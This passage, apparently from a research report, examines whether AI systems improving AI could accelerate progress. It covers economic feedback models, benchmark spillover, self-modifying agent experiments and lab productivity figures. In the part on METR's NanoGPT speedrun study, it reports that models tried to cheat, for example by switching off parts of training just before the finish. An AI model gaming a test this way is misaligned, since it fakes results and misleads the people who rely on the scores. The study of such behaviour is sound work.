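| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.09 | 0.20 |

Overall progress speeds up only until the improved step is 1.5 times as efficient as at the start, then slows. Growth in that step's own efficiency keeps speeding up until the step is three times as efficient, and even at ten times it is slightly faster than at the start. By then, the whole process is improving at a fifth of its original pace. Engineers who work on the improved step could therefore correctly report that AI has sped up their progress while progress in the loop as a whole is slowing.

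In this example, the process can at most double in efficiency. If the untouched step used only 5 percent of the computing at the start, the limit would be twentyfold, and the spurt could last much longer. The economists expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

AI that does research also needs to improve in two ways at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, but people still do the rest and slow the research down. If only capability improves, AI spreads the same computing over more tasks. The slower of the two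 improvements sets the long-run pace of progress.

In this model AI never takes over every task, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough. If that share falls from 20 to 10 percent, then with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the most research that people could achieve with unlimited AI help rises almost sixfold, because the same number of people can concentrate on half as many tasks.

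### Sectors that speed one another up

A lagging part can hold back the others, as the examples so far show, but parts can also help one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that several sectors can accelerate together even when none would alone.

Suppose software and chips each have a feedback of 0.5, as in the workshop's first chain of gains. Each sector on its own would turn an initial gain of 10 percentage points into a total gain of 20 points.

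Gains can also pass between the two sectors, since better software helps engineers design chips and better chips run more software experiments. If this cross-feedback is 0.4, a 10-point gain in both sectors leads to another 9 points in each, 5 from the sector's own gain and 4 from the other's. The total feedback is 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9, so each gain is still smaller than the last, but the gains add up to 100 points in each sector instead of 20. If the cross-feedback is 0.6, the total is 1.1, and the gains keep growing, from 10 points to 11, then 12.1.

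The total gain grows each round even if only software improves at first. A 10-point gain in software leads to gains of 5 points in software and 6 in chips, a total of 11. The next round adds 6.1 points in software and 6 in chips, a total of 12.1.

But help has to flow both ways. If the cross-feedback differs in the two directions, the total is 0.5 plus the square root of their product. Strengths of 1.2 and 0.3 therefore work as well as 0.6 and 0.6. If software helps chips but chips don't help software, the product is zero and the total is back to 0.5, however much chips benefit. (For more sectors, economists put all the strengths in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which plays the same role as the total here.)

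Davidson and colleagues add a financial feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and simulated growth becomes infinite within six years.

Like Jones and Tonetti, Davidson's team includes bottlenecks, but it finds that they don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The two results look like opposites, and *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 paper on AI and innovation, contrasts them, but the dispute is mostly about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti take their pace from decades of American history, and Davidson's team takes its pace from recent AI. The historical pace is better documented, but it comes from machines that each did a few things, while one AI system can start on many tasks at once.

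Links between tasks don't always change the long-run pace of automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms use data to automate tasks, and data from one task can help automate others, which is called a spillover. When tasks depend on one another, automation advances about as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. Stronger spillovers then give a one-time boost, and extending them to more tasks has little effect on the pace. When tasks can easily replace one another, the same spillovers can turn a decline in automation into a rise.

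### Do AI abilities rise together?

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the results of dozens of models on standard tests and found that a single factor accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Because scores are so closely related, it makes sense to combine them, as the research group Epoch AI does when it merges many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

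In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar general factor and a smaller one, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. Models with high scores were better at working as agents, and worse at mathematics and working with images, than their general level suggested.

Leading models still differ in this way, though not by much. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index overall, 170 on its mathematics tests and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software engineering. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the much later Claude Opus 4.8 at 16 points.

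Correlations between models' scores on different skills don't show that one ability improves another. Developers train each new model with more computing power and data, and they work on mathematics, code and many other skills at once, so all the scores could rise together even if training on one skill did nothing for the rest. To find out whether a gain spreads, researchers have to change the training in one subject and test the model on others.

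Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found in 2024 that training models on code improved their performance in other subjects, but far less than it improved their programming. They compared fairly small models trained with and without code. Code improved performance on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent and on general knowledge by up to 4.2 percent, while performance on programming rose twelvefold.

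Whether a model's gains in mathematics spread to other subjects seems to depend on how it was trained. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics improved little at other tasks. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, in two ways. The gains carried over well to other subjects when the model learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, but it often got worse at other tasks when it learned to copy worked solutions. The trial-and-error result is more encouraging than the research on people, in which brain training had no measurable effect on unrelated tasks.

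### A test on real work

Benchmarks may exaggerate how far abilities spread. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them. Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 percent.

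In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors. The two new models were nearly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's models had not improved at this work since October, while Anthropic's had improved a great deal. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

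With so few tasks, two or three of them could account for much of the 17 points. Another test puts the models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Large differences between models may therefore not show in a single score, and which model looks better depends on the mix of tasks.

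Progress on benchmarks eventually reaches other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, at least as well as a paid professional. When the test began, the best system met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The increase was partly due to better software around the models, and about five projects in six still fell below the standard. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind people in some important areas.

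### Is spillover the rule or the exception?

The general factor in benchmark scores and the steady spread of AI into new kinds of work support the view that gains in one ability normally spread to others. The evidence is strong for improvements that affect a whole model, such as more computing, more data or a better general training method, which tend to raise almost every ability, though by different amounts. The rapid improvement in the freelance results also counts against the view that AI will remain specialised in mathematics and code.

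The sceptical view fits better when developers train a model for a particular skill. In Aryabumi's experiment, gains outside programming were small, and in the work by Huan's team, the result depended on how the model learned. Which view applies to recursive self-improvement therefore depends on what AI researchers discover. An AI that finds a better way to train any model could improve itself at nearly everything, while one that speeds up a particular calculation mainly saves computing power.

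Even if a gain spreads to many other abilities, models may remain weak at parts of research. In Epoch's tests, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses matter more for self-improvement than a low score on video animation would, because an AI that can't recognise a good result will have trouble choosing which improvements to build on.

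## What happens when AI systems are set to improve AI?

An AI system that works on its own successor has to choose which changes to keep. In small experiments, an agent edits its own program, the new version attempts a set of tasks, and its score determines whether later versions build on it.

Agents of this kind combine a language model with an ordinary program, called a harness, that gives the model tools, selects its input text and runs the code it writes. Most of these experiments change only the harness, because rewriting it is far cheaper than training a new model.

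### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helped.

The experiment began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the software picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well and had produced few new versions. That agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then tried 10 programming tasks, and if it could still edit code, it tried 50 more. The archive also kept mediocre versions, because some led to better ones later.

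After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20 percent. It had given itself features a programmer might add, such as the ability to view part of a file instead of the whole, or to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same.

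In a comparison run, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon tapered off. So the later agents were better at improving agents than the first one was, which is the kind of feedback recursive self-improvement needs. But the experiment doesn't show that improvements came faster and faster. New models have also raised scores on this test more than the rewritten harness did. According to Anthropic, models went from scoring in the low single digits to nearly solving the test in two years.

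The Darwin Gödel Machine still relied on a fixed, handmade procedure for choosing what each agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure too, again with a fixed model and fixed tests. They then measured the ability to improve separately from the ability to do tasks. They took the part that makes improvements from agents that had practised reviewing papers and training simulated robots, and applied it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and couldn't change itself during them.

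Accuracy typically did not improve with the original improving part, but it rose from zero to 63 percent with the evolved one. The evolved part had learned to keep a record of scores and notes on what had worked, which helped in the new subject.

This is the clearest case of an AI agent getting better at improving agents, but the size of the gain is misleading. The starting grader scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. In longer runs of 200 rounds, where the improving part could also change, agents that began with the evolved version reached 64 percent and those that began from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that could be chance. The evolved version seems to have given agents a head start more than a higher final score.

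### Better agents or better improvers?

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of this research, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. They recommend giving an old and a new improver the same starting system and resources, then comparing what each achieves.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind, which they call an ignition test. In their system, AIDE², an inner agent gets a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent and keeps the rewrite only if it raises the inner agent's score on hidden data.

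In eight days the outer agent tried 99 rewrites of the inner agent and kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Five of the seven improvements came in the first 50 attempts. The outer agent itself never changed, so there was no reason to expect it to find improvements faster over time.

For the ignition test, they put an improved inner agent in the outer role and compared it with the previous outer agent, which engineers had built. Each did three runs of 50 attempts. The average final score was 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 attempts, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but the runs varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. A useful result would need many more runs,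 which the company considered too expensive.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, got a clearer answer with a system that can change its training data, its harness and its model's weights. A separate part of the system chooses which of these to change next, and revises how it chooses after each round of improvement. In the first round, the average score of a fairly small open model on four tests of coding, science and mathematics rose from 40 to 51.

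They then gave the improved system to both the original improver and the revised one. With the same budget, not counting what was used to revise the improver, the original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. After five terms, the total gain was 20.7 points with the original improver and 26.2 when the improver kept revising itself.

The gains nevertheless shrank. By the fifth term, the original improver added 0.7 points and the revised one 1.4. On average, each term's gain was about half the previous term's with the original improver and about 60 percent of it with the revised one. These ratios correspond to k values of roughly 0.5 and 0.6 in the workshop's chain of gains.

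Scores can't rise above 100, so some slowing is inevitable. But even with revision, the system also removed a shrinking share of its remaining errors, from about 18 percent in the first term to 4 percent in the fifth. Gains also shrank when six leading models rewrote their own harnesses. Their average score on a test of command-line work rose by 7.3 points, then 2.8, then 1.2.

| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed | Change in score | Did later versions improve faster? |
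|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Model, tests, choice of parents | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | They made better edits than the original, but nobody measured acceleration |
| Hyperagents | Harness, including the improvement procedure | Model, tests, choice of parents | 0% to 71% on judging papers | Faster start in a new subject, similar final score |
| AIDE² | Harness of the inner agent | Models, tests, outer agent | 0.703 to 0.778 | No clear difference |
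| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, harness, model weights, improvement policy | Tests, rules for accepting changes | 40 to 66 on average | Larger gains, but smaller each term |

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on standard hardware. It began in May 2024 with a training time of 45 minutes. By July 2026, contributors had made 82 improvements and cut the time to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup.

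METR (2026) used this record to compare the cost of human and AI research. Its staff interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1 percent of speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

A 33-fold speedup amounts to about 350 successive gains of 1 percent, which would cost nearly $900,000 at that rate. But METR estimates that the human work was worth about $250,000 in total. Both estimates are rough, but they are consistent if the early gains cost much less than the recent ones, as expected if contributors made the easy improvements first.

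METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve the record from March 2026 without human help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. METR calls the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent the agent's "expenditure horizon", and the horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

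The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the models' ideas could go into the project, but called most of them parameter tweaking. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. These results are a poor guide to the newest systems, because the study didn't include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also didn't test people and AI working together, which is how most AI research now happens.

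Success in the contest may not carry over to large models either. METR (2026) noted in an earlier analysis that a model with 124 million parameters may need very different improvements from one with more than 100 billion.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple explanation of why agents make quick progress and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If s is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and h and a measure how much searching people and agents have done, then:

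share of apples remaining = s × e^(−h−a) + (1−s) × e^(−h)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 40. Each $1,000 spent on the robot picks half of the low apples still there, and each $1,000 spent on a person picks a tenth of everything left:

| Spending | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
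|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $3,000 | 35 | 27 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 |

The person overtakes the robot at about $4,600, which would be this robot's expenditure horizon. The best plan is to spend the first $1,900 on the robot and everything after that on a person. The robot's work leaves fewer apples on the tree, but the person still picks a tenth of what remains for each $1,000. In this model, a new agent gives research a one-time jump but doesn't change its pace after that.

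Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026, agents could improve well-studied programs by as much as a person could in between a week and a month. Running the agents twice wouldn't double this, because a second identical agent would find almost nothing more to improve.

In one example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code for training a small model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 useful ones, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy hadn't found them himself, but most were small adjustments to settings. By contrast, a person working on the NanoGPT contest invented Muon, a new method for updating a model during training. Muon cut training time by 21 percent on its own, and developers have since used it for models thousands of times larger.

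How much the starting code had already been improved may also explain why a test by Anthropic gave such different results from METR's. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic's test used fresh code. METR's agents, which improved a contest record by 1.5 percent, started with code that people had been improving for almost two years, so most of the easy gains had already been made. The tasks and hardware also differed.

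A better model can find improvements that are harder to reach. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports on a version of the contest where the aim is to train the model in as few steps as possible. Two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and the better one cut the number of steps to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The company later tested 18 models in 153 runs, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Fable 5 had the best result, at 2,726 steps, followed by Opus 5 at 2,920.

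Part of that gap came from longer runs. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that after a day Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps and Opus 5 at 3,045, but Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's lasted 2.9. Even so, Fable 5 kept finding improvements long after one would expect an agent with a short reach to stall.

For the apple-picking loop to sustain itself, the apples that one robot picks must make the next robot taller, and each increase in height must be larger than the last. In Cunningham and Shetty's version, each doubling of the length of tasks that agents can handle must help them improve the next generation enough to cause more than one further doubling. Whether this happens depends on how many useful ideas are just out of reach.

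This also helps to explain why gains shrink for agents that edit only their harness. A better harness lets them find a few more improvements, but they soon run out of those the same underlying AI model can find. Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out human discoveries that bring new improvements within an agent's reach, and the help agents give to human researchers. They acknowledge that both could make progress smoother than the jumps they describe.

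### Does AI make researchers faster?

The most direct way to measure that help is to let people use AI on some tasks but not others. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

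AI tools have improved a lot since then. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group now seemed to need about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers about 4 percent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. They probably also understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the experiment, a problem that gets worse as AI becomes more useful.

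Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. When Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. METR's figure for self-reported uplift in 2026 was about twofold, and METR advises caution about both numbers. If Anthropic's staff overestimated as much as the programmers in the 2025 trial did, their true gain would be a little under threefold. But nobody knows whether people make the same mistake with tools that now do whole tasks for them.

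### Reports from inside the laboratories

AI companies also publish figures about their own work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In an October securities filing, the company reported that Claude's share was over 90 percent in September and that engineers each added more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

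If the amount of code measured research productivity, Anthropic's engineers would have become more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next. Much more likely, they asked for code they would once have considered not worth writing. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were valuable, but no one would have spent four years on them. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

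Code volume is still some evidence of uplift. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. This is well below eight and closer to survey estimates.

Research can speed up by less than the uplift to each researcher. If AI let each researcher do four times as much, and λ were 0.75 as in the earlier examples of the research equation, overall progress would be about 2.8 times as fast because some of the extra work overlaps. The gain would be smaller still if everyone had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

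Anthropic came closer to measuring research itself in September 2026, when it estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The increase is large, but the share doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If the work Claude led would have taken 26 percent of the staff's time, and they spent that time on the remaining work instead, they could get about 35 percent more done in total. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the full effect could be much larger.

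OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run its models for internal coding grew 100-fold. This measures how much OpenAI relies on AI programmers, but not what it gets from them. The share may have been tiny to begin with.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

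### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert named a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement in the title of his 2026 essay, *Lossy self-improvement*. In a lossy loop, AI does improve AI, but much of each gain is lost before it can contribute to the next. Cunningham and Shetty mention Lambert among people who think agents can contribute to research on their own but mostly make the easiest improvements.

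The experiments had many such losses. AIDE² discarded 92 of its 99 rewrites, and noisy scores may have led it to keep some that didn't help. METR's agents spent part of their budget on shortcuts that would have been useless in practice. The agents in Anthropic's safety project found a method that worked in their test but not cleanly at full scale. Anthropic also expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

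Losses slow a self-improvement loop, but the loop may still accelerate. In Burtsev's model, feedback can stay strong despite heavy losses if the potential gain is large enough. The objection based on losses is strongest where the remaining gains are visibly shrinking, as they were in MetaRSI-v1.

Anthropic's case for expecting AI to become able to improve itself begins with how AI research usually advances. New ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make models larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. The company argues that even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, people who only set direction can steer far more projects than before. Anthropic thinks this alone implies "compounding acceleration".

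The last step doesn't follow, because higher productivity doesn't by itself make the next gain larger. As Sunehag notes, progress can speed up because machines take over work from people, even if each improvement needs more computation than the last. The speed-up lasts only as long as developers can supply the extra computation.

Anthropic also expects Claude's judgement to improve. It collected 129 moments from research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64 percent. Because Anthropic chose moments where people had made poor decisions, the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its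 researchers, but it does suggest that newer models make better decisions than older ones. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, however, leading models still struggled to recognise the most important findings.

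## Is the AI research loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Uplift surveys, counts of code and contests between agents each measure one link of the loop. Researchers have to multiply these measurements together to find out whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed staff and fixed hardware. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 do this with real data. One puts today's loop below the threshold for sustained acceleration, and the other finds that recent trends lead almost exactly to that threshold.

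### Following one point around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start with a gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The better model raises research effort by some percentage. The extra effort makes algorithms more efficient, which raises the next model's score. Progress accelerates if that score rises by more than the initial one point.

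The returns to research determine how much the extra effort improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did the leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips. The returns are therefore about 1, which means that x percent more effort eventually makes algorithms about x percent more efficient.

The economists use Epoch AI's data on past models to estimate how this affects the score. A model trained with 1 percent more computing scores about 0.065 points higher, which they write as an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount, so doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

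So x percent more research effort adds 0.065 × x points to the next model. To give back a full point, x must be about 15:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Nobody has measured x, so the economists work it out from reported uplift. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, by which time the company's models had gained about 16 points. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four:

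1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4

At 9 percent, each point leads to a little under 0.6 of another point, much like the workshop example with a k of 0.6. The uplift over those 16 points would have had to be about tenfold to reach the threshold.

### How firm are these percentages?

The 9 percent per point is probably too high as an average for the period. The economists think the staff overestimated their uplift. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. A twofold uplift, the top of METR's survey range, would give only about 4 percent per point.

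Research also needs more than people. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people account for a third of research effort, quadrupling their output multiplies the total by only about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

But an average doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. Suppose the uplift was only 1.3-fold after the first eight points and reached fourfold after the next eight. Each of the later points would have raised the uplift by 15 percent, which is the threshold. The economists do think the gain per point has been growing.

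The threshold itself is just as uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. The table below keeps the economists' other numbers and changes only that one:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
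| 3-fold (the economists' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of model development) | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10-fold (all of model development, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9 percent would be enough for acceleration, but the 3 percent that allows for the cost of chips would still be too low. The loop was therefore probably below the threshold on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but we can't say by how much, or whether this is still true of the newest models.

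The economists also suggest a way to estimate x without asking anyone about uplift. Older research on how far extra computing can make up for a weaker model implies that one point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes into running AI researchers gives x. At the upper figure, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers for x to reach 15 percent. At the lower figure, even the whole budget would barely be enough. Companies don't publish this share, and the economists think it is still fairly low. It has probably been rising fast, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share for internal coding suggests.

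In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. Chan and colleagues accept that the loop was below the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Where recent trends lead

Tadepalli asks what would happen if recent trends in AI continued while staff and hardware stayed fixed. Capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency have separate returns to research, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

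Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed to run an AI at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the staff of leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of them. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. The completion times of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the returns come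 to 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency didn't improve fast enough. The reverse happened in 7 percent, and both were too slow in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

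The efficiency figure matters most. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerated, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Leaving out the lowest, which is far below the others, would raise the returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, so whether the loop is close to the threshold or well above it can depend on a judgement about one source.

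The 3.45 figure looks safer but rests on little data about long tasks. Tadepalli had measured times for only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while many research projects take months. If the calculation includes every task longer than an hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 30 percent of the remaining work instead of 60 percent, and the returns fall to about 1.4.

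### Why both papers can be right

The two papers use similar values for how quickly research gets harder, with returns of 1 and 1.07. They differ mainly in how much of the research AI does.

If machines do a tenth of the workshop's toolmaking, making them 1 percent better raises total toolmaking by about 0.1 percent. With returns of 1.07, the strength of the loop is then 0.11. If machines do nine-tenths of the work, the same improvement raises the total by 0.9 percent and the strength is 0.96. In this simplified case, the strength passes 1 only when machines do about 94 percent of the toolmaking.

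Cunningham and colleagues measured the loop while people were still doing much of the work, whereas Tadepalli's condition applies after AI has taken over nearly all of it. A loop can therefore be well below the threshold now and cross it later, although Tadepalli's model doesn't predict when. In the example, slightly lower returns, 0.95 instead of 1.07, would make progress slow down even if machines did all the toolmaking.

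### If AI did all the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI R&D is fully automated. Progress then accelerates if the returns to research are above 1, and they estimate the returns at between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden simulated this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, accounting for the jump in speed when full automation arrives, the diminishing returns to having many researchers work at once, and how far software is from its ultimate limits.

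Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns in several fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had earlier made an estimate for chess programs. Tadepalli compares these results:

| Estimate | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
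| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it.

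Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use a technique called residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the effort behind these models. If effort in the uncounted fields grew more slowly than effort in language research, the true returns are higher than the estimates.

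Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been possible only because of bigger computers. If so, the returns would be lower with fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise the estimated returns.

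Chan's team also calculated how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's figures held after full automation. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

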